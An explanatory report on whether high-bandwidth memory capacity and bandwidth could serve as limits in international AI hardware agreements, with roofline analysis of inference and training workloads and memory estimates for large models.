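# Limiting AI Hardware by Memory: High-Bandwidth Memory Capacity and Bandwidth as Treaty Quantities

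## AI memory and proposals to limit computing hardware

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of computer memory that sits directly beside the processor in most advanced AI chips. It holds the numbers that make up an AI model and feeds them to the processor, which does the calculating. Researchers worried about advanced AI have drafted international agreements that would slow or halt its development by limiting computing hardware. Nearly all of them measure hardware by how many calculations it performs or could perform. A memory cap would instead be an agreed limit on the memory that a state may hold, install or produce for AI. No treaty limits memory today, and the agreements that would limit calculations are only drafts.

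### Inside an AI chip package

An AI chip is a package that contains several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic die is the processor and does the arithmetic. Next to it are several stacks of memory. Each stack has a base die at the bottom, which handles traffic between the memory and the processor. Above it are usually 8 to 16 dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Tiny vertical electrical connections, known as through-silicon vias, run through the stack and join the dies. According to Micron, an American memory manufacturer, the benefit is that data flows straight through the silicon instead of travelling around the edges of the chips.

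The logic die and the HBM stacks sit together on an interposer, a flat piece of silicon with very fine wiring. Some packages use small silicon bridges instead, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. Ordinary memory connects to its processor across the motherboard, through relatively narrow channels. HBM is close enough to the processor for designers to run many more channels side by side, which moves far more data for less power, as AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains.

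Factories make HBM separately from the processor, and a later packaging step joins the two, usually on interposers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, as The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* describes. This matters for a treaty because governments can count or withhold the memory before it is attached to a processor. The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. AI Frontiers puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

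The industry developed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because processor speeds were improving far faster than memory bandwidth, a problem William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. The South Korean company SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013. AMD used HBM in a graphics processor for video games in 2015, and Nvidia announced a data-centre chip with it the next year. *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the research organisation RAND, describes HBM as a component of most leading AI chips.

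### Capacity, bandwidth and the other kinds of memory

A treaty could limit two properties of memory, capacity and bandwidth. Capacity is how much data the memory holds, in gigabytes (GB). Bandwidth is how much data moves between memory and processor each second, in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s). AI Frontiers compares an AI chip to a factory in which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is both the stockroom (capacity) and the conveyor belt (bandwidth). Low bandwidth leaves the processor idle while it waits for data, even if capacity is large, and some jobs cannot start at all if capacity is too small.

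A stack of HBM4, the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory, holds up to 64 GB and transfers 2,048 GB/s, according to Wikipedia's *High Bandwidth Memory*. At that rate, a processor could read a full stack in about a thirtieth of a second. Micron advertises more than 2.8 TB/s for its HBM4.

HBM is one of five kinds of memory that matter here. The table runs roughly from fast and small to slow and large.

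| Memory | Where it sits | Speed and size |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Inside the logic die | Fastest of all, but very little fits |
| HBM | In stacks beside the logic die, in the same package | The fastest DRAM, with tens of gigabytes per stack |
| GDDR | In separate chips around a graphics processor | Slower than HBM; common in gaming cards |
| LPDDR | Close to the processor in phones, laptops and some servers | Slower again; its designers put low power use first |
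| DDR | In plug-in modules on the motherboard | Usually the slowest, but a server can hold a great deal of it |

SRAM is the only memory type in the table that is not DRAM. It takes up room on the processor's own silicon and, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, costs more than 100 times as much per byte as DRAM. The other four types differ mainly in how manufacturers package the dies and wire them to the processor, so the table's order is only rough. A designer can raise the total bandwidth of GDDR or LPDDR by attaching more chips in parallel, though this takes more space and power.

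### Why an agreement would limit hardware

Most people who want to restrict advanced AI care about what the systems can do, and hardware is a proxy for that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans until it can proceed safely. They would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. An inspector can at least define and measure the amount of computing used in training.

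Hardware is also easier to control than software and research papers, which anyone can copy. Frontier AI takes thousands of costly, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the critical parts. Large sites are also hard to conceal. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, mostly by its cooling equipment. They show that this method fails for a site that draws a hundredth as much power, because it fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling on the outside.

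The comparison starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. In practice, this means monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding any that a state has hidden. All three tasks require first deciding how much capacity is enough to break an agreement and what unit to measure it in.

Hardware limits alone would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, so their draft restricts AI research too.

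### What the published proposals count

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation went into training a model, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip can compute.

Speeds are awkward to compare between chips, because a chip calculates faster with shorter, less precise numbers. US export rules deal with this through a rating called total processing performance, or TPP, and Scher and colleagues adopt the same formula:

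TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. One H100-equivalent is that much processing performance, whatever chip provides it.

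The MIRI draft, first published in November 2025, uses both kinds of measure. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For further training of existing models, the prohibition would start at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues chose the numbers.

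For hardware, the draft requires states to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit. The hardware limit also supports the limits on training by slowing anyone who tries to evade them with a single unmonitored cluster. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, and real training runs take longer because they do not reach full speed.

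Memory has a minor role in the proposal by Scher and colleagues. They acknowledge that HBM is important for training, but write that it and other chip metrics "matter less than the number of operations per second". Their monitoring of chip production would cover the factories that make HBM, and they suggest that inspectors could recognise an AI chip partly by its large HBM capacity. The draft agreement would also let its technical body restrict the memory bandwidth at which installed chips run, to help inspectors tell the permitted use of existing models from prohibited training.

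MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute's revised text also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a secret training run over many small clusters. If a chip had the arithmetic speed of an H100 but twice its 80 GB of memory, an operator could keep sixteen of them unmonitored under the original wording but only eight under the revised wording.

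This is still a trigger for monitoring, so a state could own as much memory as it liked, provided that it kept the clusters in declared facilities. The draft comes closest to a national ceiling by giving a council the power to limit the number of AI chips produced each year. The council would begin with the United States and China as its only members.

Other proposals also set limits on arithmetic operations. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* of the same year would both prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's table of thresholds. Both would also require a licence for fast hardware, starting at 10^17 FLOP/s (roughly 100 H100s) in Miotti's plan and 10^18 FLOP/s (roughly 1,000 H100s) in Aguirre's. Four of the eight proposals in the table give no threshold, and none gives one for memory.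 *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), an earlier review, lists suggested limits from 10^21 FLOP, in a treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, from the campaign group PauseAI. The proposals hardly differ in the unit they use, but their FLOP limits span a factor of a million.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that every cluster threshold proposed or enacted until then counted only computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) has since adopted Rahman's idea of a maximum amount of memory for unmonitored clusters. That maximum is also a trigger, since clusters above it would have to be monitored. Outside the treaty literature, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on competition with China, recommended memory bandwidth as one of four measures for deciding which AI chips American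 companies may sell in China. As of December 2026, no published proposal appears to cap the memory that a state may hold, install or produce.

### The argument for a memory cap

Nobody seems to have made the full case for such a cap in print, so it has to be assembled from its parts. It needs roughly four premises:

1. Memory limits AI systems more tightly than arithmetic does.
2. A treaty can define memory so that substitutes do not escape the cap.
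3. Inspectors can count memory more easily than FLOP.
4. Rivals with unequal memory industries would accept the cap.

A cap that replaced the limits on arithmetic would need all four. MIRI's 1,280 GB trigger needs much less because it works alongside an arithmetic limit and does not require any state to give up memory.

The claim that memory is the tighter limit can refer to individual chips or to the industry. For individual chips, AI Frontiers reports that processors often sit idle while they wait for data. For the industry, The Next Platform reports that the supply of HBM largely determines how many AI chips reach the market. A cap on HBM production could therefore restrict the supply of chips even if arithmetic were the limit inside each one. Scher and colleagues judge instead that operations per second matter more, but they had training in mind, and running a finished model is a different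 kind of work. All three sources are informed but make general statements without measurements to support them, and which limit is tighter probably depends on the task.

Defining which memory a treaty should limit looks difficult, because HBM shares its basic technology, DRAM, with the memory in phones and laptops. A limit on HBM alone would give chip designers a reason to design chips that use GDDR or LPDDR instead, while a limit on all DRAM would cover most of the world's electronics.

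Memory is easier to count than the FLOP used in a training run, because an inspector can find the memory in the chip package but cannot tell from the hardware how many operations it has performed. However, the chip's model determines its processing power in H100-equivalents just as it determines its memory capacity. Counting memory is therefore useful only if it is also easier than counting H100-equivalents. The best chance of this is probably at the factory, since three companies make 97% of the world's HBM by wafer production.

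Two of those companies are South Korean and the third is American, while Chinese manufacturers are several years behind, so the same limit in gigabytes would burden countries unequally. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and a cap on arithmetic would face much of the same distrust. A memory cap would also require China to accept a limit on the component that Chinese chipmakers find especially hard to make.

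## When memory speed limits an AI system and when arithmetic does

An AI chip has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them, and the slower of the two limits its speed. The case for a memory cap starts from the premise that fetching is usually slower. For bandwidth, a rough check of this premise needs only two figures from the chip's specifications and one about the task.

### The roofline model

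Suppose a task takes F operations and has to read B bytes from memory. A chip that performs P operations per second needs at least F / P seconds for the arithmetic. If its memory delivers W bytes per second, it needs at least B / W seconds for the reading. Chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the task takes at least as long as the slower job. Dividing F by that time gives the highest speed the chip can reach:

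Attainable speed = the lesser of P and W × (F / B)

The ratio F / B is the task's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) introduced the formula to help programmers work out why their software ran slowly. The name comes from the shape of the graph, in which attainable speed rises with intensity and then levels off at the chip's peak. It levels off at P / W operations per byte, the break-even intensity. A task below this intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while a task above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

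One example compares two AMD processors with the same peak memory bandwidth. The newer one did arithmetic slightly more than four times as fast, which moved the break-even point between memory and arithmetic limits from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A task that performed one operation per byte could not benefit from the faster arithmetic.

The H100 does 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and has a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so its break-even intensity is 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. Nvidia advertises twice that arithmetic speed, but only with sparsity, a shortcut that works for models in which at least half of the weights (the numbers that make up the model) are zero.

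Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for Chinese customers and kept its arithmetic speed under the US limits. It does 148 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives its bandwidth as 4.0 TB/s, so its break-even is only 37 operations per byte. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 119% of its bandwidth, so comparing the two chips is a convenient test of whether arithmetic or bandwidth matters.

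Faster memory lowers the break-even point even if the processor stays the same. The H200 combines the H100's processor with more advanced HBM, and *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts its break-even point at about 206. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates 214 for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with faster memory and somewhat slower arithmetic.

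### Writing an answer for one user

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a trained model, known as inference, has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The chip therefore has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token.

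Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. Writing one token means reading 70 GB. The chip does one multiplication and one addition with each weight, so the arithmetic intensity is 2, far below the break-even of either chip. Bandwidth sets the speed:

- H100: 3,350 GB/s / 70 GB = about 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 GB/s / 70 GB = about 57 tokens per second

At 48 tokens per second, the H100 performs 6.7 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of its maximum rate with 8-bit numbers. The H20 generates tokens 19% faster despite its much weaker processor.

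This is almost exactly the figure that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used in April 2025 when it urged the US government to stop sales of the H20. IFP wrote that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, based on an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) put the advantage at over 20%. When it was published, Nvidia had samples of the H20 but had not begun mass production. The match with the ratio of the chips' bandwidths suggests that the 20% applies to decode with few users. It is a poor guide to inference in general, because the H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many people at once.

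Even for a single user, real systems can fall far short of the formula's upper limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips. With one of them and a context of 2,048 tokens, the L4, a small chip with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100, which has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, reached only 27% and generated tokens only about four times as fast as the L4.

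Chen traced part of the gap to the time the computer's main processor spends launching each small piece of work on the AI chip. Launching the whole sequence in one go made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, but the H100 still reached only about a third of its limit. The gap should be smaller for larger models, because reading their weights takes longer while the fixed delays stay roughly the same. For small models, though, comparing chips by gigabytes per second would overstate the faster chip's advantage.

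Two other measurements support the view that memory speed usually limits decode. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that the main calculations in single-user decode on an H200 wait on memory at any clock speed, whereas a slower clock does slow prefill. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) used profiling software to find out why processors stall. In decode, they usually stalled waiting for data, and rarely because the arithmetic pipelines were too busy to accept work. Some of decode's multiplications stalled instead because they needed the results of earlier instructions.

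### Serving many users at once

Companies usually group requests to a large model into batches, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user in the batch. With 8-bit weights, each user adds 2 operations per byte read. The H100 and H20 also calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which raises their break-even intensities to about 591 and 74 operations per byte. The H100 therefore breaks even at about 295 simultaneous users and the H20 at about 37.

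For the 70-billion-weight model, the formula gives these upper limits on the number of tokens per second for all users together:

| Users at once | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 10 | 479 | 571 |
| 37 | 1,770 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 4,790 | 2,110 |
| 295 | 14,100 | 2,110 |

The H20 is faster with up to about 44 users. Beyond that the H100 is faster, and with 295 users it is almost seven times as fast. One H100 does not have enough memory for that many users of this model, but spreading the model over several chips adds arithmetic and bandwidth in the same proportion, so the comparison still holds.

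The table leaves out the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for all earlier tokens, which the model rereads for each new token. Every user has a separate cache, so a larger batch means more reading as well as more arithmetic. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, measured the effect on an H100 with four models of 1.3 to 13 billion weights. Larger batches raised the arithmetic intensity of the multiplications with weights but hardly changed that of attention, the step that uses the cache. For a model with 2.7 billion weights, going from 1 user to 256 raised output 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. Recasens and colleagues found that output levels off in large batches because memory bandwidth runs out first, not because the arithmetic units are full, as many engineers had assumed.

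Their models were small and, by 2025, old. Newer designs shrink the cache or do more arithmetic with each byte of it, which makes arithmetic more likely to be the limit. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* describes the arithmetic units of Nvidia's newer B200 chip as close to saturation when it serves 64 to 128 requests at once. DeepSeek-R1, the model in that test, has a compressed cache, which may explain much of the difference.

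Memory speed remains the limit at much larger batch sizes in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. If a model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, the average expert handles only one token in 32. A chip like the H100 would then need about 9,400 users in the batch, instead of 295, before arithmetic became the limit for the experts. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) name this design as one reason why inference needs more and more memory. They add that large models have to run on several chips, which exchange many small messages during decode. The delay on each message can matter more than the network's bandwidth, and neither faster memory nor faster arithmetic removes it.

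The best available comparison of the H20 and the H100 under heavy load comes from two tests published by LMSYS, an open-source AI group. Both served DeepSeek models, which are mixtures of experts:

| | Input tokens per second, per server | Output tokens per second, per server | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 52,300 | 22,300 | 2,000 tokens |
| H20 | 16,500 | 5,700 | 4,096 tokens |

The H100 figures are from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), and the H20 figures are from *Together with SGLang*. The H100 servers generated 3.9 times as many tokens per second as the H20 servers. The exact ratio is not reliable, because the tests differed in software and setup, and the H20 test used longer prompts, which require reading more cache. But even if the longer prompts had halved the H20's output, the H100 would still be almost twice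 as fast in decode, the stage where the H20 is supposed to be faster.

Even so, the H20 is still useful for inference. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes it as still widely deployed and shows how to run a model with 1.6 trillion weights on it. The H20 is best at giving fast answers to relatively few users per chip. An operator who cares more about total output can use larger batches, which slow each answer somewhat and make arithmetic speed matter more.

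### Reading prompts and pretraining

Prefill has high arithmetic intensity even with a single user. The chip applies each weight to every token of the prompt in one pass, so the weight multiplications for a 4,000-token prompt have the same arithmetic intensity as those in decode for 4,000 users at once.

*HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports measurements of prefill on an A100, the predecessor of the H100, with four models of 4 to 32 billion weights. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the chip ran at more than 70% of its peak arithmetic speed and left about 97% of its memory bandwidth unused. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that one model, Qwen3, needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. It also notes that mixture-of-experts designs are pushing some prefill work towards the memory limit because, as in decode, each expert receives only a fraction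 of the tokens.

Chip companies have started to build for this difference. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the version for prefill has 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and probably uses a cheaper kind of memory than HBM. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the other version, which has 4 TB/s and suits decode. This choice suggests that bandwidth matters more in decode than in prefill.

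Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, resembles prefill because every token is already available and the system processes large batches of text together. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read both matrices and write the result, which makes 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits each. The intensity is therefore n / 3 operations per byte, provided that the chip moves each number only once. For n = 8,192, it is about 2,700, nine times the H100's break-even.

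IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) accordingly compares chips by arithmetic per dollar for training and by bandwidth per dollar for inference. It estimates that the H200 matches Nvidia's newer B300 in bandwidth per dollar but offers only 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. Although the choice of metrics reflects a judgement about typical workloads and not a measurement of training runs, it agrees with the calculation above and with Ma and Patterson's description of prefill as similar to training and often compute-bound.

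The Chinese company Tencent may have trained a model called Hunyuan-Large on H20s. IFP calculated in April 2025 that training it on 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, depending on what share of their peak speed the chips reached. The same number of H100s, at the same share of their peak speed, would need about 18 to 40 days. The H20s' 19% advantage in total memory bandwidth would not reduce this difference in training time.

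The other common limit in pretraining is the network. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Epoch AI points out that this communication overhead grows with the number of chips and leaves their arithmetic units idle part of the time. Idle units may therefore be waiting for data from another chip, even when HBM is fast enough.

### Reinforcement learning

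Developers now put much more computing than before into reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model writes many attempts at a problem, such as a proof or a piece of software. A program or another model scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The adjustment is similar to pretraining, but writing the attempts is decode. IFP gave this use of decode, and the use of inference to produce artificial training data, as reasons to control chips like the H20.

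How much bandwidth matters here depends on the share of the run spent writing. If writing takes 60% of the time and bandwidth limits all of it, halving the bandwidth would make the run 60% longer. IFP gives no measurements of the real share, which probably varies a lot between developers and tasks.

Developers can also reduce this effect by having the system write thousands of attempts in parallel, which raises its arithmetic intensity and is practical because no user is waiting for them. This works less well if the attempts are very long, because each has its own growing cache, or if only a few long attempts are still running towards the end of a round. Reinforcement learning makes bandwidth more important for training than it was a few years ago, but nobody seems to have shown that bandwidth has become the main limit.

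### The growing memory wall

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is still widening, so memory speed limits more and more tasks. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers increased 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth increased 17-fold. AI mostly uses shorter numbers, for which the gap is wider.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Across all of Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth about every 3.4 years. For the best chip of each year, the doubling times were 1.32 and 2.68 years. If these best-chip rates held for another decade, arithmetic speed would grow about 190-fold and bandwidth about 13-fold, making the break-even intensity roughly 14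 times as high as today. Part of the past growth in arithmetic speed came from one-off changes, especially the matrix-multiplication units Nvidia added in 2017, so the trend may not continue at the same pace.

Ma and Patterson estimate that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth also rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make.

Individual chips do not follow the trend neatly. Newer ones gain much of their speed from using shorter numbers, which also fit more weights into each byte, so their break-even intensities are hard to compare. To make the chips comparable, the last column of the following table shows how many tokens a chip must process each time it reads the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) provides the figures for the B200 and for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, and Epoch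 AI provides those for the B300 and the Ascend chips. Rubin's arithmetic speed is Nvidia's claim.

| Chip | Number length | Arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Tokens per reading at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 16-bit | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |
| Ascend 950DT (decode) | 4-bit | 2,000 | 4.0 | 125 |
| H200 | 16-bit | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4,500 | 8 | 281 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
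| Ascend 950PR (prefill) | 4-bit | 2,000 | 1.6 | 313 |
| B300 | 4-bit | 13,500 | 8 | 422 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 50,000 | about 20 | 625 |

The B200's ratio of 8-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth is close to the H100's, because Nvidia raised both by similar factors. The large increases in this ratio come with 4-bit numbers, which developers can use only where the loss of precision does little harm. For a company that runs its models at 8 bits, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, known as the memory wall, has grown less since 2022 than the long-term trend would suggest.

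Arithmetic and bandwidth both improved in the earlier step from the A100 to the H100, but the break-even rose too. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that bandwidth now limits decode over a wider range of batch sizes.

### The premise that survives for bandwidth

Memory bandwidth limits decode more tightly than arithmetic does, unless the operator can serve very large batches with small caches. This is not true of all AI workloads, but decode is a large part of what AI chips do. Analysts whom IFP cited in early 2025 expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026.

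A cap on total bandwidth would therefore mainly restrict how many answers a country's AI systems could write and how quickly, though it would also slow some reinforcement learning. Pretraining would be much harder to restrict this way. An H100 with a ninth of its bandwidth, about 360 GB/s, could still multiply the large matrices in the example above at full speed. That is close to the bandwidth of the L4, a much smaller chip. Some smaller steps in training do less arithmetic per byte, so a real run would start to slow before bandwidth fell that far. Even so, a state that wanted to pretrain models under such a cap could design chips with fast arithmetic and low memory bandwidth.

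A bandwidth cap would most restrict the use of existing models, but most of the draft agreements set their limits on training, and MIRI's draft would explicitly allow people to go on using existing models. A limit on arithmetic would do less to restrict that use. It would count an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, while a limit on bandwidth would count it as 1.19. An agreement meant to restrict both pretraining and the large-scale use of models would have reason to limit both bandwidth and arithmetic.

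## How much memory large models need

If an AI system's data does not fit in its chips' memory, the operator has to add chips or keep some of the data in slower memory elsewhere. Capacity is a tighter limit than arithmetic speed if everything the system has to store exceeds the memory on the chips its operator would buy for their speed anyway.

### Weights, training state and cache

A finished model needs room for its weights, which engineers also call parameters:

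Memory for weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model weight takes 2 bytes at 16 bits and 1 byte at 8 bits. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, so its weights need 810 GB at 16 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone fill just over ten H100s.

Training takes much more memory, because the system also stores the data it uses to adjust the weights. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the requirement for Adam, a widely used optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), when it works with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

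| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight itself, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| A running average of past gradients | 4 |
| A running average of their squares | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The training state therefore takes about 16 bytes per weight. For GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, that is 24 GB, while the finished model takes 3 GB. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure. Some newer optimisers keep only one running average, which would lower the figure to about 12 bytes if everything else stayed the same.

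The 16 bytes do not include activations, the intermediate results kept while processing a batch of text. Their size depends on both the model and the amount of text. For GPT-2 and a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at 60 GB, more than twice the training state. Storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others cuts this to about 8 GB but requires 33% more computation. Activations take up a smaller share of memory in larger models. With the same recomputation, a model with 100 billion weights needs around 60 GB of activations for a batch of 32, compared with 1,600 GB of training state. However, chips that work on separate batches each need room for their own activations, so the total grows with the size of the cluster.

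The third item is the KV cache, which a model fills while it reads a prompt and writes an answer:

KV cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens × users

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer stores several pairs of number lists, each with a "key" and a "value". The number of key-value heads is the number of pairs, the head size is the length of each list, and the factor of 2 accounts for the two lists in each pair.

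### Storing all the experts

The memory a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on how many weights it stores, while the arithmetic depends on how many it uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 stores 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of operations that each model needs per token of training text. The memory figures below follow from the formulas.

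| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Weights used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Finished model at 8 bits | 405 GB | 671 GB |
| Training state | 6.5 TB | 10.7 TB |
| Operations per training token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 needs 1.7 times as much memory as Llama but about a tenth as much arithmetic. A limit on FLOP therefore favours models with many rarely used experts, while a limit on memory would favour dense models, because every expert would count in full. A developer who faced only one of these limits could shift somewhat towards the design it favours.

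All the experts have to be in memory because the model chooses among them separately for each token and in each layer. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that this holds even though only a small fraction of the weights is active at a time. The memory does not have to be fast, though, if there is only one user. Zhao and colleagues report that the program KTransformers can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a $10,000 server with a consumer graphics card. Such a card holds a few tens of gigabytes at most, so nearly all the weights must be in the server's ordinary memory. The speed is tolerable because the server reads only 37 billion weights for each token.

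With many users this stops working, because their tokens need different experts. Park, Jeun and colleagues (2026), in *SlimWise*, give a formula for the number of experts in a layer that at least one user needs at a given step:

Experts in use = m × [1 − (1 − k / m)^B]

Here m is the number of experts in the layer, k is the number that each token uses, and B is the number of users. The fraction k / m is the chance that one token uses a particular expert, so (1 − k / m)^B is the chance that nobody does. For a layer with 256 experts, of which each token uses 8, the formula gives:

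| Users at once | Experts in use | Share of all experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3% |
| 16 | 102 | 40% |
| 32 | 163 | 64% |
| 64 | 222 | 87% |
| 128 | 252 | 98% |

The formula assumes that all experts are used equally often. In practice some are used more than others, so the share in use rises more slowly as users are added. Park and colleagues measured about 75% at 64 users in a Qwen model with this layout, and nearly 100% in their largest batch. *XShare* (2026) reports 62% for 32 users and 95% for 64. The share rises faster in models with fewer experts. With 128 experts instead of 256, *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) estimates that 16 users would need 82 of them.

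A company that serves dozens of people at once therefore needs most of the experts at every step, and keeping them in slow memory would delay everyone's responses. Such a company needs 671 GB of fast memory to run DeepSeek-V3. Using only 37 billion weights per token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required.

### Long contexts and reasoning

The cache can take up more memory than the weights. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 KB. The next table applies this figure to users who each fill the model's maximum context of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

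| Users at once | Cache | Cache plus 16-bit weights | H100s needed to hold both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 GB | 876 GB | 11 |
| 10 | 661 GB | 1,471 GB | 19 |
| 100 | 6,606 GB | 7,416 GB | 93 |

The weights take up most of the memory when a model serves a single user, but with 100 users the caches take up eight times as much memory as the weights. These figures assume that each user has an extremely long context. A short chat of 2,000 tokens needs only about 1 GB of cache.

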